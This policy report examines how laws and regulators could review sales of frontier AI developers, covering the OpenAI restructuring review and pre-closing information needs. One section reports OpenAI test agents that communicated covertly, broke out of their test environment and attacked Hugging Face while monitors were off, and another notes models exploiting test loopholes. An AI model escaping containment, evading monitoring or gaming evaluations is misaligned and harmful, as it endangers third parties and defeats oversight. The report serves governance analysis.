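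The act also covers purchases of assets alone, including software, algorithms and other valuable information, which is broad enough to include model weights. It applies whenever someone gains the use of an asset or more control over its use, so a licence can be enough. In July 2022 the government blocked the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The government could use the same power to block the licence in a licence-and-hire deal, but not the hiring.

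The British review can cover domestic as well as foreign buyers, and foreign developers that do business or have customers in Britain. Officials have 30 working days to decide whether to call in a deal for a full assessment, which takes up to 30 more and can be extended by 45. Officials consider what the target does, who the buyer is and how much control it gains. Ministers can then clear the deal, impose conditions or block it.

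The act does not define national security, so ministers could reasonably include a model that helps its users attack power grids. They would find it harder to include safety failures such as a chatbot's harm to teenagers. The power is also discretionary, and if one American developer bought another, British ministers might prefer to leave the review to the American government.

### The export directive of June 2026

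On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the US government's fastest known intervention over a frontier model, and it did not involve a deal. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Commerce cited reports that users could override Fable 5's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to limit access to US citizens, so it disabled both models worldwide.

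Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) note in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce reserved the right to revisit the matter. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the order's legal basis, and a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued after it lost access. Anthropic did not test the order in court because it chose to cooperate.

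A similar order could interfere with a takeover. If Commerce placed export controls on a model, sending its weights to a foreign buyer would need a licence, and giving them to the buyer's foreign employees in the United States could need one too. In the Larkfield example, each foreign national among the 860 people who gained access to the checkpoint after the sale might have needed a licence.

The directive also shows that officials will act on weak safeguards when they see a security risk. But export controls apply to a model only when a foreign person gets access to it, so an American buyer with an all-American staff could take over the same weights without a licence. An order that names one company may also not bind a later owner until the government issues a new order.

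The White House had created a more regular procedure ten days earlier. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to submit certain models for government review for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the process starts when a developer plans to release a model, so a sale of the company would not start it.

### AI safety laws in force or passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. The law has no procedure for approving a change of ownership. If a new owner materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

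These duties continue in a share purchase and may become stricter. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards the $500 million a year that makes a developer "large", so a start-up can become a large developer when a big company buys it.

SB 53 is less certain to cover the buyer in an asset purchase. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A company that bought finished weights and only ran them could argue that it had done neither. That argument would be harder to make if the company trained the model further, because SB 53 counts computing power from both the original training and later modifications.

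The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 transferred a developer's duties to any buyer that received full intellectual property rights in a model, provided that the seller kept none. New York amended the act heavily in early 2026, before its start date of 1 January 2027, so the clause may not apply in that form. Even the original wording would not have covered a licence-and-hire deal, where the seller keeps its rights.

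Illinois also passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, in 2026, but it is not known to include any power over takeovers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the federal draft that followed shortly afterwards.

Two further Californian laws cover assessors. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that examine AI models for risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both could increase the supply of qualified assessors that a takeover rule would need, but neither requires an assessment when a developer is sold.

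The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on providers of models that may pose systemic risks, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can use these powers around the time of a takeover, but a takeover does not trigger them, and the AI Office cannot block the transfer of shares.

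A company that bought a model's weights and sold access under its own name would probably become the provider. The act's definition of a provider leaves some doubt, because it refers to a company that develops a model or has one developed. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to update their safety report on a model if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. A new owner that dropped important filters would probably have to update the report, but only after it had taken control.

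### The FRONTIER Act

A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closer to the subject than any of these laws. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, and also by the date of "any transfer of ownership of a frontier model". The bill would require filing but not approval, so a developer could file on the day of closing, and officials would have no right to delay the deal while they read the statement.

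The statement would cover ownership, not safety. A privately held developer would name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. A listed developer would name only holders of 50% or more. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes only when counted together, so its statement might name nobody. The penalty for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 0.04% of what AMD paid for World Labs.

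Another provision could produce an actual safety assessment. A "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems and would report at least every six months. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could order an extra assessment at any time to monitor significant changes in risk. The bill's examples are a critical incident and a substantial modification to the developer's model, system or operations. A takeover that would replace the safety staff or move the model weights could plausibly qualify. The provision doesn't prevent the under secretary from ordering an assessment before the deal closes, but the under secretary couldn't make the companies wait for the result.

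Many takeover targets would be too small for this provision. It covers only very large developers, which together with their affiliates have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months. Inflection had raised only about $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired its staff. A small developer could qualify after a much larger company bought it, because affiliates' figures count. Even then, it would have 90 days after qualifying to hire its verification organisation, and during that time staff are most likely to leave and the new owner is most likely to change access to the weights.

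Only one of these powers in the U.S. House of Representatives bill explicitly covers successors. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its development, release or internal use suspended or restricted. The order could also restrict use by particular people or require specific safeguards. It would bind the developer's successors and, unless it provided otherwise, cover modified versions of the model. A developer could not escape it by selling the weights. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10 million per violation per day. But the bill requires, roughly, an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and a buyer that planned to weaken safeguards would seldom pose such a risk.

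The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, published a summary of a new version, with the full text to follow. The new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the other main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.

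The November version would also override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so a state could probably require an assessment before a sale. The July version might have prevented such a requirement, because it would have prohibited new state obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models.

### California's November proposals

California may be the first state to try something stricter. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) adds that the state would license auditors and might assign them to developers instead of letting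 developers choose. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

Neither list of recommendations includes a rule on mergers, successors or sales of weights. If California required continuous outside testing, however, a buyer or regulator would have recent findings to start from when a deal was proposed. An auditor assigned by the state would also have less reason to please a developer seeking a buyer. These are still only proposals. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

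### Gaps by form of deal

The table covers an American developer that also has customers in Britain. "Possible" means the authority would have jurisdiction only if the deal met further conditions, such as a minimum size or a suspected security risk. The table leaves out two reviews that depend on the developer's legal or financial position. State attorneys general can review some transactions under charity law, and a court usually has to approve an insolvency sale.

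| Form of deal | US merger filing | UK merger review | CFIUS | UK national security review | AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase, American buyer | Yes, above the size threshold | Possible | No | Possible | Duties continue |
| Share purchase, foreign buyer | Yes, above the size threshold | Possible | Yes | Possible | Duties continue |
| Purchase of model weights alone | Yes, above the size threshold | Only if the assets amount to a business | Only if the buyer is foreign and the assets amount to a business | Possible | Unclear whether the buyer takes on the duties |
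| Minority stake | Often, but passive stakes up to 10% are exempt | Only with material influence | Only for foreign investors with control or special rights | Possible | Duties continue |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Usually not | Possible, as with Inflection | Unlikely, and only if the buyer is foreign | Possible for the licence, not for the hiring | Original developer keeps the duties |
| Recapitalisation without an outside buyer | Only if a holder's stake crosses a threshold | Only if someone gains a higher level of control | Only if a foreign holder gains control or special rights | Possible if someone gains more control | Duties continue |
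| **Can AI safety decide the outcome?** | Only as an aspect of competition | Not unless a minister adds it as a ground | Only as national security | Only as national security | Yes for use of the model, but not for the sale |

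## How two attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring

No frontier developer has come closer to a safety review before a change in its structure than OpenAI did before its recapitalisation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the two states' chief legal officers, examined the plan for more than a year. They let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, several on safety. But nothing they published shows that anyone tested OpenAI's models, its safeguards or the security of its model weights.

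### Why charity law applied

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

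A charity has no shareholders who could sue the directors for selling its property too cheaply or abandoning its purpose, so state law gives the job of holding them to account to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that for OpenAI these are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

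Charity law let both attorneys general consider whether the deal served the nonprofit's mission, which no merger authority could have done. That mission includes developing AGI safely, so their reviews could cover safety. They had this power because of OpenAI's unusual history of control by a charity. No charity ever controlled xAI, so charity law gave them no comparable say when SpaceX bought it.

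### From the first plan to the sign-off

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more power over safety than any other minority shareholder.

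In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

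Jennings's office says OpenAI changed its plan after prompting from her and Bonta. If that is right, the change was the most important result of the review, and it came almost six months before the deal closed. But the petitioners and a group of former employees and legal advocates were pressing for the same thing, and Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the conversion, so it is hard to tell how much the two officials achieved on their own.

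OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final plan on 10 and 13 October 2025. Its agreement with Bonta is dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, when the recapitalisation took effect. Musk's lawyer called this a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Bonta's office had been investigating for a year and a half before the agreement, though only two weeks passed between the last notice and the agreement, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

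### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

Jennings hired outside lawyers and, as an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. One of her aims was to ensure that the nonprofit received fair financial treatment. Her announcement does not include the bank's valuation or method, and Moelis's analysis does not appear to be public.

Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) does not name a financial adviser working for him. It lists the deal's fairness to the nonprofit among the representations he relied on. Outsiders can therefore judge the price only from the terms OpenAI disclosed.

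The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025). This was 26% of the company, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

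This was much more than the roughly $30 billion that the nonprofit would reportedly have received under the first plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by one former employee and three legal advocates, put that $30 billion at 9% to 19% of the company. The $130 billion also exceeded the $97.4 billion that a group led by Musk had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. However, the consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both officials to reject a $100 billion stake.

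Whether the Foundation was paid for giving up control depends on how much control it gave up. Taylor says the nonprofit remains in control, so by his account there was little to pay for. Not For Private Gain called the change "a significant downgrade" because the nonprofit had controlled the management of the whole business. The nonprofit now has direct approval rights mainly over safety and a few structural decisions. It also lost a right OpenAI had once reserved for it, to decide how to use AGI.

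The profit caps were probably the most valuable thing the nonprofit gave up, and OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in force at the time of the deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nonprofit was entitled to 2% of the first $1 trillion OpenAI paid out and to everything above that. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old rules, while a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.02 trillion under the old rules, while the stake would bring it $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added.

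In this example, the two arrangements are worth the same at total payouts of about $1.3 trillion. Below that, the nonprofit gains from the deal, and above it, the nonprofit loses unless the warrant makes up the difference. A valuer would have to estimate how likely OpenAI was to become enormously profitable, the outcome the caps were meant for. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation because they don't know the caps, the size of the warrant or Moelis's assumptions.

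The price also affects safety. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and that this could bias its safety committee. The committee's members sit on the board of the nonprofit, which owns the warrant, though they don't own it personally.

### The safety commitments

The attorneys general did more on the question of who makes safety decisions. These are the main commitments they obtained:

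- On safety and security issues, directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval.
- The committee can require protective measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
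- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. Zico Kolter was chair at the time of the deal.
- Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must also have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts to review the deal at the nonprofit's expense.

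These conditions have several weak points. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so those directors were supervising themselves. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The public documents don't fully define "safety and security", and a September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is not public.

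Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

The notice requirement comes closest to an assessment before a takeover. If someone tried to buy OpenAI, California could hire people to examine its models and security. The nonprofit would have to supply all material facts before the notice counted as filed. But three weeks is short for technical work, and the memorandum does not explicitly let the attorney general block the deal, so the attorney general might have to go to court.

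A sale of model weights alone or a licence-and-hire deal might also require no notice. The nonprofit must approve any sale of material assets, but it has to notify California only of a change of control and a few other changes, such as a new mission.

### No technical assessment on record

Jennings's announcement mentions lawyers and a bank but nobody who examined OpenAI's technology. California's memorandum refers to advisers to the attorney general without giving their names or fields. Neither document mentions testing models, inspecting safeguards or checking who could copy the weights, and neither state appears to have published any such work.

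The two offices may have done some technical work privately. But this is less likely because Bonta states in his memorandum that he is "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations that OpenAI asserted were accurate. He would have had little reason to accept that wording if he had commissioned independent tests.

The attorneys general had reasonable grounds to focus on governance. Test results go out of date within months, and OpenAI has trained new models since October 2025. A committee with the power to halt a release can also deal with risks that nobody foresaw when the deal closed. Charity lawyers know how to write and enforce directors' duties, but few could judge a test of a model's ability to attack computer networks.

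The reviews left the public with no independent record of OpenAI's safety position when the restructuring closed. Such a record could have listed how many people had access to unreleased checkpoints, which experiments ran under monitoring and how many staff worked on safety. Without it, neither critics nor the company can show whether safety has deteriorated since.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's first year under the agreement, attributes the closure of four OpenAI safety teams to the restructuring. But two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the deal. Closing the other two may have weakened safety work, or OpenAI may have moved the same people elsewhere. The main safety commitments don't require the company to keep any particular team or number of staff.

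### The first year

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. His testimony partly answers Weissman's charge that the nonprofit never imposed its values.

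Kolter's testimony is limited evidence about the deal. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee had its powers before the recapitalisation, so some of the delays may have happened under the old structure. At most, the testimony shows that the committee used powers the attorneys general preserved.

The committee's resources are less reassuring. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A contract requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but that contract is not public.

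Not For Private Gain also criticised how OpenAI applied its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. When OpenAI declared that its Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks, it had not updated the framework since April 2025. The group gave OpenAI credit for pausing some of Astra's training and tests until they met stricter security requirements.

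In its September 2026 report, the group assessed 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It marked three as potentially breached: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It rated one as partly met and the other three as uncertain or not yet due.

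Even these critics did not claim a clear breach of any commitment. But they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments on the list, and could not confirm it for some of the most important safety commitments. For instance, they could see that Kolter chaired the committee, but not whether the contract giving the committee a right of approval was still in force.

OpenAI has since met the requirement for another nonprofit director who does not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. California's wording requires a "current" director, which might have meant someone already on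 the board in 2025, but *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets the requirement. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

Christiano brings technical expertise that the committee needs. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, but he will now stay out of all its model evaluations and all its matters involving OpenAI. The appointment therefore strengthened oversight inside OpenAI but left the government with somewhat less expertise for its own testing.

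OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report by the end of November 2026, though Not For Private Gain expected it around the anniversary of the deal in late October. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first one, so OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late yet.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that Nvidia later agreed to buy. The incident was the hardest test so far of the commitments OpenAI had made nine months earlier.

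OpenAI had several warnings, according to accounts that Not For Private Gain collected. From 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, after a repair.

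About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

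OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also assigned the safety committee to oversee its investigation.

The public record does not show whether the committee knew about the warnings in May and June. If it did, it either failed to use its powers or judged the risk acceptable. If it didn't, the company's managers either withheld important safety information from the body meant to oversee them or did not recognise that it was important. An assessor would want the committee's papers from that period, because the remedy depends on which of these happened.

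The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the commitments. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the only drastic measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The attack came from tests inside the company, long before any decision to release the experimental models. The committee could probably have ordered protective measures for those tests, but the memorandum didn't require the company to ask the committee before running them.

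A technical review in October 2025 could have checked how OpenAI isolated its experiments, which of them ran without monitoring and who had to report a breakout to the committee. It could not have tested the models that later attacked Hugging Face. It also might not have found the weaknesses behind the attack, because OpenAI may have changed its test environment in the eight months in between.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The figure of more than 80 comes from OpenAI's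 own reports of lost control, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

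Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum. He could have used the same laws against a developer that had never made commitments to him. He also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. When he approved the recapitalisation in 2025, he relied on information from OpenAI and secured quarterly meetings with its senior managers. If his accusation is accurate, those meetings were not an adequate substitute for a right to inspect.

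OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. On the day of the lawsuit, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would start independent work inside the company on its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This work comes closer to a technical assessment than anything in the 2025 review, but it began a year after the deal and the memorandum did not require it.

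### How California reviews hospital sales

California already uses a stricter procedure when a nonprofit sells a hospital. Under state law, the seller needs the attorney general's written consent, and the attorney general must consider the effect on local health care as well as the price. For larger hospitals, or where a deal could significantly affect access to care, an independent expert writes a health care impact statement. It covers effects on emergency services, care for poor patients and staff, among others, and can include recommended conditions to reduce any harm.

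| | Nonprofit hospital sale in California | OpenAI's recapitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Attorney general's power** | Must consent before the sale | Could object and go to court |
| **Time for the decision** | Normally 90 days, with a possible 45-day extension | No fixed period for the year-long review |
| **Public meeting** | Required | Not required |
| **Financial advice** | Attorney general can hire experts at the parties' expense | Delaware hired Moelis |
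| **Expert report on effects on the public** | Independent health care impact statement | None published |
| **Later compliance** | Conditions often last for years, sometimes with an outside monitor | Meetings, annual reports and notice of major changes |

Under the hospital procedure, an attorney general without medical expertise can hire experts to review how a sale would affect patients. A similar report on an AI developer could describe how a deal would change access to the model weights, the monitoring of experiments and the staffing of safety teams. California would probably need new legislation to make such a report compulsory, and a rule based on charity law would still cover only developers that a nonprofit owns or controls.

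Hospital experts also have an easier task because they can count emergency beds, look up how many poor patients a hospital treats and estimate how far people would have to travel if it closed. An AI assessor can count the people with access to a checkpoint, but has no equally settled way to measure how likely a model is to escape from a test environment. The assessor's report would have to separate verified facts from judgements about risk.

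Conditions can also drive a buyer away. In 2015 California's attorney general approved the sale of six Catholic hospitals to Prime Healthcare on condition that it keep most of them open and maintain many of their services for ten years. Prime withdrew and blamed the conditions, and the hospitals had to find another investor while they were losing money.

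## What information a regulator would need before the deal closes

An expert assessing a hospital sale can start from records of beds, staff and patients. Frontier developers also keep records that bear on safety, but they don't have to include them in merger filings. A regulator would have to request these records from both companies soon after they signed the deal, then use them to decide whether to clear it, attach conditions or wait for more tests.

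Published proposals for routine safety reporting cover much of what the seller would have to supply. The items on staff retention, outside parties' rights and the buyer's plans are inferred from earlier deals, in which safety staff left, a second company received a licence to the technology and new managers took over.

| Item | Decision it informs | Who holds it | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
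| Models and checkpoints | Which models to review | Research teams | An unreleased model more dangerous than any product |
| Copies of the weights and people with access | Whether to freeze access during the handover | Security staff, cloud suppliers | A forgotten copy outside the main defences |
| Dangerous-capability results | How strict the conditions should be | Test teams, outside evaluators | A model close to a threshold |
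| Safeguards and what they depend on | Which teams and services the buyer must keep | Safety and product teams | A filter that will fail when its engineers leave |
| Incidents and open faults | What the seller must repair before closing | Security and legal staff | A fault that will spread to the buyer's systems |
| Safety promises | Which promises to make binding | Legal, policy and sales staff | A promise that lapses with the sale |
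| Outside parties' rights | Whether anyone besides the buyer needs conditions | Lawyers, licensees, lenders | Another organisation with the same weights |
| Computing contracts | Whether the models will have to move, and how soon | Finance staff, cloud suppliers | A hurried transfer of weights |
| Key safety staff and retention terms | Whether to require better retention offers | Personnel staff, the buyer | Resignations timed to the payout |
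| The buyer's framework, security, intended uses and plans for the safety team | Whether this buyer is suitable, and on what terms | The buyer | Most of what will change after closing |

### Proposals for routine reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could regularly give governments, including current and upcoming training runs, test results, safety incidents, safeguards and the security of model weights. Only governments would see the details of training and planned applications, but other participating developers and outside experts would also see information about risks and safeguards. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind.

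In a takeover, the seller could similarly send technical details to the regulator alone and give the buyer a summary of the risks it would be taking on. The buyer may be a competitor, and it would keep whatever it had learned if the deal fell through.

The US government once required part of this information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the results of tests in which people attacked the model to find its weaknesses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

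Kolt and colleagues left open whether developers should report a set number of days before or after a release, or when a model reaches a capability or risk threshold, which may be harder to define. Timing is easier to set in a takeover, because the deadline can be counted from the signing date. But many months can pass between signing and closing, as they probably will for Nvidia and Hugging Face, and a developer may train a new model in that time. The companies would therefore have to update the file shortly before closing.

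If all developers were under a stricter security regime, a regulator would already have much of the information it needed about the seller when a deal came up. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched three that could apply to AI. In the most demanding one, developers of high-risk models would register those models, submit security plans, report incidents and file quarterly risk reports. This burden would also fall on developers that nobody was trying to buy.

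### Models, copies and access

The inventory should include models still in training. If a training run ends a month after closing, the new owner will decide how to test the resulting model and whether to release it. For each checkpoint, the seller should give the date, the computing power used, the tests completed and whether it has been trained to refuse harmful requests. A list of products would omit checkpoints without this refusal training, which are probably the most useful to a thief.

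The list of copies of the model weights has to be complete, so it should include backups and copies on researchers' test machines. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns that a thief can get around otherwise comprehensive defences by stealing a less secure extra copy. It urges developers to move all copies to a few monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A regulator therefore has no agreed limit to apply, but it can compare the number of people with access before the deal with the number the buyer plans. It should separately count people who can copy the weights and people who can only run the model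 through a restricted interface, because RAND considers such interfaces a good way to let more people work with a model safely.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale defines each security level by the attackers a developer could probably stop, which makes it more useful to a regulator than a seller's vague claim of "industry-leading" security.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
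|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and the developer's own insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

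RAND put insiders and criminal groups together at level 3 because stopping either takes a similar investment. The insiders have far less money, but they already have access. Level 4 requires four independent layers of security and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, which would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when customers were using the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write a detailed standard for level 5.

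Level 4 also includes vetting investors and other people in positions of influence. A developer at that level would presumably have to vet its buyer before closing. If it didn't, its security could fall below level 4 when the new owner took control, even if its technical safeguards hadn't changed.

Developers rarely say which security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but noted that none had said so publicly. This is one person's undated guess, but if it is roughly right, many developers could not reliably stop a determined employee from stealing the weights. A takeover could increase that risk because it can leave a company with many unhappy employees.

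A single security level can also mislead, because strong defences against hackers don't make up for weak checks on staff. The seller should therefore report the level of its least protected copy of the model and list the security measures that copy lacks. RAND calls the levels a rough tool for relating security measures to likely results, but doesn't say which level a given model needs. The regulator would have to decide that from the model's abilities.

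Staff also know things that aren't in the weights, such as a cheaper way to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five security levels for this know-how, parallel to those for weights. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because a person can pass it on in a short conversation. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2, so the file should give both levels.

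This distinction is especially useful in a licence-and-hire deal, where the buyer gets the know-how by hiring people, whatever happens to the weights. Connecting the two companies' systems creates another risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with wide access to a company's code can reveal restricted information to staff who shouldn't see it. If the buyer's assistant could search the seller's code, far more people might be able to find the seller's restricted information.

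### Abilities, safeguards and incidents

For each test result, the regulator needs to know which checkpoint the developer tested and when, which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities. For biological tests, Kolt and colleagues would also ask for the size and skills of the test team and details of any extra training the team gave the model.

A reassuring test result may be wrong or out of date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. It also found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. A model that looked safe in January might be dangerous by June if the buyer added training or tools. The seller should also list the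 tests it planned but hasn't run. Otherwise the regulator couldn't tell whether a blank entry meant that a test found nothing dangerous or that it was never run.

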